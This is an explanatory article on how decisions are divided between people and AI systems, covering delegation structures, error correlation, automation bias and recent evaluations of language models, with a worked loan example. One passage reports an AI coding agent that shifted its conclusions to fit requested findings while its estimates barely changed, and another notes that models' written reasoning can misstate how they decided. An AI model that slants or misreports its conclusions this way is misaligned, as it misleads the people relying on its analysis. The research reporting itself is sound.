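# Dividing decisions between people and AI: full delegation, sequences and combined judgments

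## What dividing a decision between people and AI means

People and AI systems now share many decisions that people once made alone. A bank's software scores a loan application before an officer sees it. A recruiter reads only the CVs that a program has ranked highest, and a radiologist and an image classifier examine the same scan. In each case somebody has chosen how the person and the AI work together, and that choice affects how often the outcome is right and which mistakes go undetected. Psychologists and engineers have studied this problem since 1951, at first for machines in general. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) is the central treatment of AI in organisations, and it matches ways of combining human and AI decisions to features of the task.

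A decision is a choice of one option from an *alternative set*, the options open to whoever decides. The set can be as small as "approve or refuse" or include thousands of candidates. A *decision structure* determines who judges, in what order, and whose judgment counts. The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) used a closely related term, "architecture", in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* for an organisation's structure of information gathering, communication and decision making. They started from the fact that everyone makes mistakes and asked how different architectures combine those mistakes. Their judges were all human, but the same question applies when one of them is a machine.

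### Five structures

Under *full delegation*, AI makes the decision and no person reviews the individual case. For example, people choose a spam filter and can retrieve messages from the junk folder later, but nobody checks a message before the filter moves it.

In an *AI-first sequence*, AI narrows the options or recommends one, and then a person decides. For example, software might select a shortlist of 20 from 600 applicants, and a recruiter then interviews from that shortlist. The recruiter makes the final decision on those 20 but has no say over the 580 applicants the software excluded.

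In a *human-first sequence*, a person narrows the options or gives a judgment, and AI then evaluates or decides. A couple looking for a flat, for example, might mark eight they like and let a program find the one with the shortest combined commute.

With a *split by case*, AI decides the cases it handles well and passes the others to people. Mail-sorting machines, for example, read most addresses and send the illegible envelopes to a clerk. Computer scientists call this structure deferral. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) point out that it works by delegation, since only one of the two parties makes the final judgment in each case.

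In an *aggregated structure*, the person and the AI judge every case independently, and a fixed rule combines their judgments. For example, a clinic might have a radiologist and a program read each mammogram without seeing the other's reading, and call the patient back if either finds something suspicious. Duplicating physical work is rarely useful, but combining two judgments of the same case can correct errors in either one.

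These structures differ in more than how much work is automated. A lending system could collect the records, estimate the risk, draft the contract and write the letter, and still leave the decision with a loan officer. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) therefore separates the actor who performs an activity from the party with authority, meaning permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents, participants often described workflows in which AI would do large parts of a task while people kept authority at the important decision points.

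However, a person can have formal authority over a decision but little real control. Zheng and colleagues observe that whoever controls which alternatives and evidence reach the decider can shape the outcome without holding any right of approval. The recruiter's software has that kind of influence. A description of a decision structure is therefore incomplete if it names only the person who signs off.

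### Two mistakes with different prices

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A *false approval* accepts a case that should be rejected, and a *false refusal* rejects one that should be accepted. An imaginary lender with invented numbers can illustrate how these mistakes differ between ways of dividing the decision.

The lender has 1,000 applications. Of these, 800 are sound, meaning the borrower would repay, and 200 are unsound. A loan officer approves 85% of the sound applications and 25% of the unsound ones. An AI system approves 90% of the sound applications and 20% of the unsound ones. A false refusal costs the lender 1 unit in lost business, and a false approval costs 5 units in bad debt. Unless stated otherwise, the officer and the AI err independently.

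Suppose the officer works alone. The officer refuses 15% of the 800 sound applications, which makes 120 false refusals, and approves 25% of the 200 unsound ones, which makes 50 false approvals. The cost is 120 × 1 + 50 × 5 = 370 units. A lender that refused everybody would lose 800 units and one that approved everybody would lose 1,000, so the officer is clearly worth having. But the 50 false approvals are under a third of the mistakes and account for more than two thirds of the cost, which the officer's accuracy of 83% does not show.

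The model in Sah and Stiglitz has the same form as the lender's problem, with a pool of good and bad projects and fallible judges who tell one another only their verdicts. They compared a "hierarchy", in which two judges must both approve a project, with a "polyarchy", in which one approval is enough. The results below are for both arrangements in the loan example, with a second, equally able officer whose errors are independent of the first's.

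| Who decides | False refusals | False approvals | Share of decisions right | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 120 | 50 | 83% | 370 |
| Two officers, both must approve | 222 | 12.5 | 77% | 284.5 |
| Two officers, one approval is enough | 18 | 87.5 | 89% | 455.5 |

The officers in the table are equally good at judging loans under either rule, so the rule alone raises the cost from 284.5 units for the strict pair to 455.5 for the lenient pair. The strict pair is right less often than a single officer but saves the lender money, while the lenient pair is right more often but costs more. This is because the two officers disagree on 279 applications, of which 204 are sound and 75 unsound. Refusing them all costs 204 units, while approving them all costs 75 × 5 = 375. Sah and Stiglitz's general condition is that requiring a second approval pays when a split verdict should count as a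 refusal, and it pays more as bad projects become more common or more expensive.

These totals leave out the cost of the officers' time. Sah and Stiglitz stress that enough fallible judges in the right arrangement could screen perfectly, and that only the cost of deciding prevents this. The table also shows that adding a second human judge under a sensible rule saves the lender 85.5 units. So if an officer paired with an AI does better than an officer alone, that isn't enough to establish that the gain came from the AI rather than from having a second judge.

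### When a combination beats both parties

*Complementarity* means that the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues, who also call it synergy, specify that the final decision must be more likely to be correct than either the human judgment or the AI's. Improving only on the human judgment is usually called human augmentation. If the AI in the loan example raised the officer's accuracy from 83% to 86%, that would be augmentation without complementarity, because the AI alone is right in 88% of cases.

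The gap between the two standards is wide in practice. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), summarised in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), found that human-AI combinations did better on average than the unaided person but worse than the better of the two parties. A vendor who reports that users "perform better with AI" may mean only that they do better than they would alone. The choice of measure in the inequalities also matters. Campagner and colleagues use accuracy, but as the example of the two pairs of officers shows, accuracy and cost can rank the same structures in opposite orders. A lender for whom some mistakes cost more than others should therefore use cost in both comparisons.

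Whether complementarity is possible depends heavily on *error correlation*, the degree to which person and AI go wrong on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define it as the ordinary statistical correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the person is wrong on a case, and whether the AI is wrong on it. If the person's error rate is *e*ₕ, the AI's is *e*ₘ and the correlation is *ρ*, then the share of cases on which both are wrong is

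*e*ₕ*e*ₘ + *ρ* √(*e*ₕ(1 − *e*ₕ) *e*ₘ(1 − *e*ₘ)).

Of the 200 unsound applications, the officer wrongly approves 25% and the AI 20%. If their errors are uncorrelated, both approve 5% of the applications, or 10 bad loans. If the correlation is 0.5, both approve about 27. If the officer also makes every mistake the AI makes, both approve 40. The individual error rates are the same in all three cases, so a lender that tested the officer and the AI separately could not tell which case it was in.

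These shared mistakes matter because sensible rules for combining two judgments follow them when they agree, so they can correct a case only if at least one party is right. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. In their model, pooling the two opinions gains nothing if the radiologists trained at the same institution and share its diagnostic habits, with a correlation of 0.80, but it can help if they have different expertise and a correlation of 0.40. Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold between the two situations, but their simple formula for it is exact only when both parties do little better than chance, so it doesn't give a usable cut-off for the loan officer. The finding that higher correlation leaves less to gain from pooling is better supported than the value of the threshold.

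A person and an AI can share blind spots as readily as two people can. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that human and AI judgments may rest on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions. When they do, agreement between them confirms very little. For example, a loan officer and the lender's AI probably read the same credit file, so if the file omits a debt, both will miss it.

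Independence here means that the AI is equally likely to err on a sound application whether or not the officer does, and the same is true for unsound applications. Across all 1,000 applications, their errors are still slightly correlated, at about 0.01, because both err more often on the unsound ones. Campagner and colleagues call such independence an idealised setting, in which neither party can see the other's output when forming its own judgment.

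If the officer sees the AI's output first, the assumption may fail. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Campagner and colleagues describe eight patterns, one for each combination of right and wrong in the person's initial judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision. Automation bias encourages the pattern in which the person starts out right but adopts the AI's wrong answer. In the opposite failure, the person starts out wrong and keeps that answer despite correct advice. A lender that trains its officers to distrust the AI may therefore only replace the first failure with the second.

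Automation bias weakens a human check on AI by letting individual errors through and by leading the person to adopt the AI's errors. This raises the correlation between their errors, which needs to be low for the check to work. Zheng and colleagues warn that human approval can become ceremonial under these conditions. They argue that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. In seven clinical case studies, however, Campagner and colleagues found that complementarity could survive automation bias as long as the errors of clinicians and AI remained sufficiently different.

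### From Fitts's list to the 2019 framework

The first systematic attempt to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. In 1951, American researchers under the psychologist Paul Fitts published a report on air navigation that listed what people and machines each seemed to do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints both lists in full. People appeared better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines appeared better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

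Taken literally, the lists assign each function to whichever party performs it better. Several entries in the human column no longer hold, most obviously pattern perception and information storage. Fitts's group expected this, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do". Later critics objected to the method. Some asked why a task should belong to only one performer when either could do it acceptably. Others, notably Dekker and Woods in 2002, denied that people and computers have fixed strengths, since automation changes the work that remains for people. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a good approximation that captures the main regularity of automation, which is that machines take over where they outperform people. That is a fair description of what engineers have done, but the list is an incomplete guide to shared decisions because it compares two performers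 one function at a time. The loan AI beats the officer on both sound and unsound applications, so following the list literally would mean removing the officer without checking whether the two make the same mistakes.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles. A distant operator cannot steer every movement of such a vehicle and has to supervise a partly autonomous machine. They introduced levels of automation, a scale that runs from a person who does everything, through a computer that suggests options or acts once the person approves, to a computer that acts without consulting anybody. The scale drew attention to intermediate arrangements but ordered them all along one dimension.

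Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, removed that restriction. They distinguished four classes of function (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out) and let each have its own level of automation. A lender could fully automate collecting credit records and paying out approved loans, almost fully automate estimating risk, and leave the lending decision to an officer. They also proposed judging such designs first by their effects on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the harm its decisions could cause.

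These models were developed for operators and control systems. Shrestha and colleagues took the question into management research with a *California Management Review* article on how to design an organisation's decisions. Their three categories are full delegation, sequences in either direction, and aggregation. They choose among them by comparing human and AI decision making on five features: how specifically the search can be defined, how interpretable the decision must be, how many alternatives there are, how quickly the decision is needed, and how replicable it should be.

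## Describing the task by five features

Under the 2019 framework, managers describe the task before choosing a structure. Shrestha and colleagues advised them to compare each of the task's five features with the strengths of people and AI. People judge in context and can explain themselves, while AI filters many options and predicts accurately. The University of Lausanne reported that the article was among the ten most cited recent articles in its journal, based on 2021 data.

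Two later works make the framework easier to apply. *A Contingent Approach to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Carpanese, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, gives the definitions and the conditions that favour most of the structures. *How I use artificial intelligence to make better decisions in business* (Ariño, 2025) turns the five features into questions for managers.

### Rating a task

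*Specificity* is how precisely somebody can state the options and the goal before the search begins. According to a summary of the framework published by Ganpat University, with Shrestha as contributor, an AI system needs a mathematical formula for the goal, while people can start on a poorly defined problem. You can rate a task by asking whether two capable strangers, given the same instructions, would rank the same options in the same order. They would for delivery routes if the instruction is to minimise driving time, but they probably wouldn't for a change of brand identity. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Calibrate AI Use to the Decision at Hand* contrasts these two kinds of decision and notes that a rebranding contains narrow parts, such as demand forecasts and pricing experiments. A firm can rate those parts separately and give them a different structure from the rest.

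*Interpretability* is how well people can understand how and why a decision was made. In 2019, people worried that the most accurate models were black boxes, whose calculations nobody could follow. The Ganpat summary gives the example of doctors who cannot interpret a model's output, and says that more interpretable algorithms are usually less accurate. Readers can ask of their own task whether somebody could demand the reasons for a decision and get it reversed if nobody could supply them. A streaming service doesn't have to justify recommending a dull film. But Ariño describes a chauffeur-driven car company that let an algorithm choose which drivers to dismiss, and had to reinstate several of them because its managers could not justify the dismissals.

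The *size of the alternative set* matters because people cope with a long list by considering only a few options, perhaps in a biased way, whereas AI can go through all of them. One way to judge the size is to estimate how many options one person could compare carefully before the deadline. Carpanese describes a technology firm that wants to buy dozens of AI startups and has hundreds of candidates, and a manufacturer that makes one or two large acquisitions a year. Only the manufacturer's managers can study every serious candidate.

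Loan decisions show that this feature is easy to misread. The imaginary lender has 1,000 applications, but each is a separate decision with only two options, approval and refusal. If the lender had money for only 100 loans and had to pick the best applicants, the 1,000 applications would form a single large alternative set. A high volume of small decisions may still be a good reason to automate because automation saves the officers' time, which the framework doesn't list as a feature.

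*Speed* is how soon the decision has to be ready. People are slower than AI on most problems that both can handle, and Georgia Tech's *A New Neural Network Makes Decisions Like a Human Would* describes the well-known trade-off by which they become less accurate when they must decide quickly. In high-frequency trading, taking an extra hour would mean missing the opportunity, and a person in the process could only cause delay. A board choosing a chief executive loses almost nothing by taking another hour, or another week.

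*Replicability* is whether the same inputs lead to the same decision each time. Two loan officers may disagree about the same application, and one officer may judge it differently on another day, while a conventional program applies the same procedure every time. A task requires replicability if giving a different answer to an identical case would be a fault. Two applicants with identical credit files should get the same loan decision, but a client who asks an advertising agency twice for a campaign idea might want a different answer the second time.

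Ariño replaces this last question with how often the choice must be made, and says that repeated choices are the most worthwhile to automate. That is sensible advice about cost, but a decision made only once may still need to be replicable. When a city awards the contract for a particular bridge, for example, the losing bidder can fairly expect that a second evaluation of the same documents would produce the same winner.

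### From features to structures

The table shows which values of the five features favour each structure. The first three rows follow Carpanese's summary of the 2019 framework. Carpanese describes uses of the aggregated structure, such as investment decisions, but does not rate the features for it, so the last row is an inference from the tasks for which Carpanese and Ariño recommend working in parallel.

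| Structure | Specificity | Need for interpretability | Alternative set | Speed | Replicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | High | Low; accuracy matters more | Large | Critical | Desirable |
| AI-first sequence | High | Higher than under full delegation | Large | Some delay is acceptable | May be lower |
| Human-first sequence | High | Can be met if a person reviews the AI's evaluation | Small | Slower if a person reviews | Lower if a person reviews |
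| Aggregated structure | Mixed: part measurable, part a matter of judgment | High | Small or medium | Usually time to deliberate | Matters less |

The last row, on the aggregated structure, is the weakest. Ariño's version, which he calls side-by-side mode, uses AI as an adviser that "never has the final say". A manager who listens to an adviser and then decides is closer to an AI-first sequence than to a fixed rule that counts both judgments. Carpanese recommends the aggregated structure for designing a wearable device, where AI would analyse market trends while people consider creative and ethical questions. The firm is in a hurry, and working in parallel is supposed to save time. Ariño and Carpanese agree that the structure suits important choices with qualitative elements, but they disagree about whether it suits urgent ones.

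The two sequences differ most clearly in the size of the set of options they suit. If there are too many options for people to examine, AI has to filter them first. If people can already name a few good candidates but comparing them would take a great deal of data, people can choose the candidates and AI can then compare them. Carpanese's two acquisitions follow this pattern. At the technology firm, AI screens hundreds of startups on public data such as patents and funding rounds, and managers then check its choices. At the manufacturer, managers pick a few targets that fit the firm's strategy and culture, and AI then evaluates them on financial and market data. One structure therefore won't suit every acquisition.

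But the manufacturer's case doesn't fit a single row. After the AI evaluates the targets, Carpanese has a person make the final decision because the stakes are high and the team has little experience with AI, and neither reason is among the five features. Okeke and Abel (2026), in *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?*, adapt the framework to company strategy. They keep replicability and the structure of the search, but add accountability and "interpretive authority". For a board, who has the right to say what a model's output means may matter more than whether the directors can follow its calculation.

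### When the features conflict

The technology firm's search for startups has conflicting requirements. Speed is critical because competitors want the same companies, which favours full delegation, but the purchases must also fit together, which calls for some human oversight. Carpanese settles on an AI-first sequence, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from the table.

Suppose the lender in the loan example starts offering loans at shop tills, where customers expect an answer within ten seconds. The lender must give a reason to everyone it refuses. The goal is specific, since a borrower either repays or doesn't, and two customers with identical files should get the same answer. Full delegation suits the goal, the deadline and the need for consistency, but fails on interpretability. An AI-first sequence offers more interpretability, but no officer can review an application in ten seconds,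 and different officers will judge identical files differently.

One could count the features and choose full delegation, which fails on one feature while the AI-first sequence fails on two. But counting gives every feature the same weight, and the result then depends on how finely one divides the list. Shrestha and colleagues define interpretability as covering both the decision process and its outcome. Counting these as two features would produce a tie. More generally, if *w* stands for the importance of a feature, full delegation is the better of the two only when

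*w*(interpretability) < *w*(speed) + *w*(replicability).

The framework does not give values for these weights or a method for finding them. The advice to match the features to the strengths of people and AI is useful when all the features favour the same structure, but it cannot determine which structure to use in a case like this one.

Even the AI-first sequence may not provide the explanations the lender needs. Suppose the AI screens all 1,000 applications and passes on only those it would approve. It refuses 80 sound and 160 unsound applications. The officer reviews the other 760 and refuses 108 sound and 30 unsound ones. The lender has then refused 378 people, but the officer can explain only 138 of those refusals, because no person examined the other 240. An officer who reviewed every application could explain every refusal, but all 1,000 customers would have to wait. The table's entry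 for interpretability therefore applies only to the options that reach the person.

The lender needs information from outside the framework. Specificity and size are mostly facts about the task, but the other three features are demands that somebody makes of the decision, so it helps to ask who makes each demand and what would happen if the lender failed to meet it. If the law requires reasons, a faster decision cannot make up for failing to give them, so the lender should rule out any structure that cannot provide them before comparing the rest. If customers merely prefer a quick answer, the lender can estimate how many would leave after waiting a minute or an hour.

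It can also measure what a lender loses by choosing a more interpretable model. Suppose a simpler scoring model, with a formula that lets anyone see the reasons for its decisions, approves 25% of unsound applications where the original AI approves 20%, and does equally well on sound ones. That means ten more false approvals per 1,000 applications, or a loss of 50 units. If the lender values fast decisions with readable reasons at more than 50 units, it should use the simpler model. The five ratings don't settle whether the stakes of a decision should override the other features.

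### Loosely stated tasks in 2026

The contrasts of 2019 still describe a scoring model like the lender's, which needs a defined target, such as repayment, and returns the same score for the same file in a fraction of a second. They describe language models less accurately, because these take instructions in ordinary words and can attempt almost any task described to them. Anyone rating a task in 2026 therefore also has to say which kind of AI would do it.

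Specificity has changed most. In an early sign of this, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, took ten business plans that founders had submitted to a European startup accelerator, a programme that funds and advises new companies, and had the language model GPT-3.5 write its own version of each. Investors were at least as interested in the AI's plans as in those of founders the accelerator had admitted. In a second study, a language model's ratings of plans from a startup competition correlated positively with those of experienced investors. Nobody had written a formula for a good business plan, which under the 2019 framework would have been a reason to leave both writing and rating plans to people.

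A model can accept a loosely stated task and still do it badly, though. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a task for which experts have no formula either. A model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and saw a clear difference in quality. The models then had to say which proposal the researcher preferred.

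The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Nearly all the other models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match the researcher's preference 77% of the time. They think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose two proposals answered different research questions.

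These scores measure agreement with experts' preferences, but nobody knows which proposals would have led to good research. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. A reader of *TASTE* on the discussion site LessWrong also objected that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and could not search the web. The paper's schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. More time might help both, but it isn't clear which would gain more.

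The experts' disagreement is just as relevant to specificity. Before discussion, and without any filter for confidence, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Discussion raised agreement to 68%, but only among judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The test of specificity is whether two capable strangers would agree, and on the raw judgments the task almost completely fails it. A low specificity rating in 2026 therefore means that nobody can easily tell whether the AI or the person has done the task well, and no longer means that AI cannot attempt it.

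*IdeaTaste* (2026) finds a similar weakness when AI has to produce the options. AI agents read the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the study compared with the papers the same research community published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions the community took, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A manager choosing from a list of AI suggestions could therefore mistake a well-written proposal for one that is likely to succeed.

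People's willingness to accept AI also depends on how structured the task is. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, finds that users tend to welcome automation of routine work but resist it when a decision calls for judgment, because they see it as a black box. So a firm may have reason to respect the specificity condition even where a language model would perform well.

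### Written reasons

Language models can explain any decision in fluent prose, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not solve the interpretability problem because the text can be an unfaithful account of how the model decided. It may leave out a consideration that decided the answer, or give reasons that played no part in it. The lender at the shop till therefore cannot count on a language model for both speed and a faithful explanation. A written explanation is still worth having, but it is weak evidence of what produced the decision.

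A model's explanation of its choice can serve as a hypothesis to test. Baig and colleagues asked models to justify each preference between two proposals in about 100 words. When both proposals answered the same research question, 42% of the justifications suggested that the model had chosen the one that answered it better, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. The instructions had told the models not to focus on this. When the researchers removed the question from what the models saw, accuracy on 18 of the same-question pairs rose by 17 percentage points. The experiment was needed to confirm that the justifications had identified a real cause.

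The lender could do the same on a small scale. If the AI's stated reason for refusing an applicant is a short employment record, an officer can lengthen the record, leave everything else unchanged and resubmit the file. If the AI still refuses, the short record was at most one of several reasons.

A conclusion can also fail to match the analysis behind it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent carried out the whole study 20 times without human help. Under neutral instructions, 10% of Claude Code's conclusions supported the hypothesis. When the instructions told it to look for supporting results, the share rose to 90%, although its statistical estimates hardly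 changed. It had dropped the rule for deciding how many estimates must agree before the evidence counts as support. A reader could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the conclusions with the estimates, but not from the conclusions alone.

The 2019 contrast also slightly overstated how well people can explain their decisions, since they can sincerely give reasons that had no influence on their choice. But an officer can answer questions about a particular case, and the lender can hold the officer responsible for the answer. When interpretability is needed because of a right of appeal, that accountability may matter more than a perfect explanation of the officer's thinking.

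### More options, more time

AI still has an advantage when there are many alternatives, and language models extend it to options described in text, such as CVs and project proposals. Scoring 600 applicants one at a time takes 600 judgments, whereas comparing every pair takes 179,700. In the *TASTE* experiments, Fable 5 matched the experts almost as often when it scored proposals singly (58% of the time) as when it compared them directly (60%).

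Language models also let people partly choose the size of the set of options. Csaszar and colleagues found that GPT-4 could keep producing distinct and reasonable scenarios for a business school's future, though it eventually began to repeat itself. A manager who starts with four options can have 400 within hours. Under the 2019 table, that would move the task from a human-first to an AI-first sequence, even though the decision is no better suited to AI. It is safer to rate the size of the set before a model enlarges it.

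Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) give a further reason not to treat size as a simple scale. They simulated people and AI searching for good solutions to problems in which the value of one choice depends on the others. When the parts of a task could proceed in parallel, AI usually did better than people, except when the people were very expert and the AI searched either a very narrow or an extremely broad range of options. The simulation used simple rules in place of human judgment, but it suggests that human expertise can matter when the range of options is very narrow or extremely broad. According to the 2019 table, people are useful mainly when there are few options.

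The old contrast between fast AI and slower people still holds for scoring models, which answer almost instantly, but language models that reason before answering face a trade-off between speed and accuracy much like the one people face. Fable 5 matched the experts' preferences 48% of the time at its lowest effort setting, no better than a coin toss, and 60% at its highest. More effort doesn't dependably improve accuracy, since Fable 5 was the only model that improved with it both when comparing proposals and when scoring them singly. Anyone who chooses AI because a decision is urgent should therefore test it at the speed the decision requires, and not rely on a result it achieved with more time.

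### The same case twice

Replicability, which was expected to be the machine's clearest advantage, is now uncertain for language models. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability that a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models that were more sensitive to the order also tended to be less accurate, even when Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders. A lender that gives a language model a bank statement followed by an employer's letter should check whether it gets the same decision with the letter first.

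Longer tasks leave more room for variation. In the immigration study, Claude Code received identical instructions 20 times and produced between 14 and 107 statistical estimates per run. Codex produced between 2 and 58. The results varied less than the methods did. Both agents and the human teams most often found no clear effect, and the spread of the agents' estimates resembled that of the human teams on most outcomes. Matching the human spread is a low standard, since the 73 teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive on the same data. An AI agent can therefore be far from perfectly replicable and still be at least as consistent as the experts it might replace.

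Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce 72 published results from an earlier study of the same question. With the original code, both agents reproduced them exactly. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of them in full detail on average. Once the agents had a description of the statistical model, they got the direction and statistical significance right more than 91% of the time. Most of the remaining differences the researchers examined came from choices missing from the published article, such as how to treat people who didn't report their income, which the agents had to guess and guessed differently from run to run.

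Replicability therefore depends partly on specificity. If the instructions leave a choice open, a language model may make it differently next time. The lender could ask the model to "approve people who seem reliable", or could define reliability by income, debts and missed payments and specify what to do when a figure is missing. The second instruction should produce more consistent decisions, but it also removes much of the freedom that made a language model attractive.

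The value of consistency also depends on the quality of the decision being repeated. Okeke and Abel warn that organisations which value consistency still need to expose errors, because an automated process can spread them at scale. The lender's AI wrongly refuses 80 sound applicants. If it is perfectly replicable, it will refuse all 80 again when they reapply with the same file. Officers whose judgment varies from day to day would approve some of them the second time, but also some unsound applicants they had rightly refused the first time.

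## Checking stakes, ambiguity and who holds the information

The five features of the 2019 framework leave out how serious a mistake would be. The lender could give a $500 loan and a $500,000 loan the same ratings, because both have a clear goal and two options, and both call for reasons and consistency. They also leave out whether anyone would notice a mistake, whether the AI has a good record on this task, and whether the officer knows something the AI doesn't. Later frameworks cover these points. Some also question whether a decision should get a single rating, since most decisions consist of smaller ones that differ.

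### Breaking a decision into parts

In 2021 the organisation scholar Phanish Puranam sorted tasks by whether people or algorithms currently do them better. Algorithms match or outperform people at some tasks, such as recognising handwriting, while people do better at others, such as judging a job applicant's integrity. At the rest, neither is clearly better, but combining their answers may work better than using either alone because some of their errors cancel out. Puranam expects algorithms to match or outperform people at more tasks as technology advances, but he thinks missing data and changing conditions could leave some tasks, perhaps including strategic decisions, where neither is clearly better.

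Combining two parties' judgments can be better than delegating to one, even when that one is better at everything, if some mistakes cost more than others. The loan AI outperforms the officer on both sound and unsound applications. If the lender only counts correct decisions, the AI should decide alone, because it gets 88% right, against 80% when the officer and the AI must both approve. But the AI alone costs the lender 280 units, compared with 238 when both must approve.

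Sorting the parts of a decision is more useful than sorting the decision as a whole. A firm that treats "hiring an accountant" as one task would probably leave it to people. If it separates reading the CVs from judging integrity, it can give the reading to AI and leave the judging to people, without either having to get better at the work.

One drawback of splitting a decision is that somebody has to make the parts fit together. University of Florida's *To hire the right job candidate* (2024) describes a common failure in which the screening software picks applicants as if it were choosing whom to hire, while the manager only wants a list of promising people to interview.

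Choosing whom to hire and choosing whom to interview are different goals. Suppose that Anna would certainly perform at 70 out of 100 in the job, and that Ben would perform at either 95 or 40, with equal probability. A firm that had to hire from the CVs alone should choose Anna, because Ben averages 67.5. But if an interview would reveal how Ben would perform, the firm should interview both, then hire Ben if he is a 95 and Anna otherwise, for an average of 82.5. Software that ranks applicants by expected performance would pass over Ben and interview a second applicant exactly like Anna, which would leave the average at 70.

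Puranam describes the division of labour along two dimensions. The first is whether only one party's output feeds directly into the final decision (a sequential arrangement) or both do (a parallel one). The second is whether the parties specialise in different tasks or perform the same one. His example is an equity analyst and an algorithm that jointly recommend whether to buy a stock. The table gives one possible version of each combination.

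| | Different tasks | The same task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The algorithm reduces 3,000 stocks to 30 using their accounts, and the analyst studies the management of those 30 and makes the recommendation | The algorithm recommends buying or not buying, and the analyst reads its answer, considers the same question and makes the recommendation |
| Parallel | The algorithm forecasts earnings while the analyst assesses the management, and a formula turns both into a recommendation | The algorithm and the analyst each decide whether to buy, and the firm buys only if both say yes |

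Both sequential versions are AI-first, but they fail in different ways. An analyst who only studies the management of 30 stocks cannot bring back a good stock that the algorithm removed. An analyst who answers the same question as the algorithm could correct any of its errors, but may repeat them because of automation bias. Anyone describing an AI-first sequence should therefore say whether the person repeats the AI's task or does a different one.

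The parallel row can be misread in a similar way. In Carpanese's plan for designing a wearable device, the AI and the people work in parallel but answer different questions, so their errors can't cancel each other. The firm may save time this way, but it shouldn't expect the gain in accuracy that comes from combining two judgments of the same case.

### Information that only one party has

A person who is worse than the AI overall may still be worth including for what they know. *On the current state of combining human and artificial intelligence* (Trunk, Birkel and Hartmann, 2020) reviewed the research on strategic decisions under uncertainty. According to RealKM's summary, *Combining human and artificial intelligence for organizational decision-making under uncertainty* (2022), the review covered 55 articles and produced a six-step model in which a group defines its goal, collects information,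 interprets it, determines the alternatives, assigns each a probability and a value, and then weighs them and decides.

The model separates explicit information, such as facts and figures about the firm, from implicit information, such as employees' experience. Researchers agreed that AI can collect, interpret and share explicit information, and a few proposed tools for capturing some implicit information. If AI collects the information and finds only what somebody has written down, the later steps will lack the implicit information, even if a person makes the final decision.

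RealKM fairly objects that the model runs in a straight line, while real decisions loop back. Looping back is a partial remedy for gaps, since a manager at the last step can reopen the second, but only if they notice the gap. Trunk and colleagues warn that AI can amplify problems in a decision process instead of reducing them, and conclude that this increases human responsibility.

Most articles in the review expected AI to play a limited part in strategy because it lacked certain human capabilities. That is much less plausible now that language models write business plans that interest investors. The point about information holds up better, because even a very capable model cannot use a fact that nobody has given it.

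Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, list having different information among the reasons a person and a model might do better together. A doctor, for instance, sees a patient's physical condition, much of which is hard to put into a form the model can use. They criticise experiments that give people and models the same information, because this removes one of the main reasons for combining them.

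Suppose that 10 of the 40 bad loans the AI approves go to people whose employer is about to close. The loan officer has heard about the closure, but it isn't in the credit file. If the officer only flags those ten applications, the lender saves 50 units. It could save the same amount without the officer by adding the employer's condition to the file. So an organization that wants to keep a person in a decision for what they know should first ask whether they could write it down. Information that comes out only in conversation is a more lasting reason to keep them, although an officer's impression of an applicant can also be a prejudice. The lender can test for this by recording the impressions and comparing them with later repayments.

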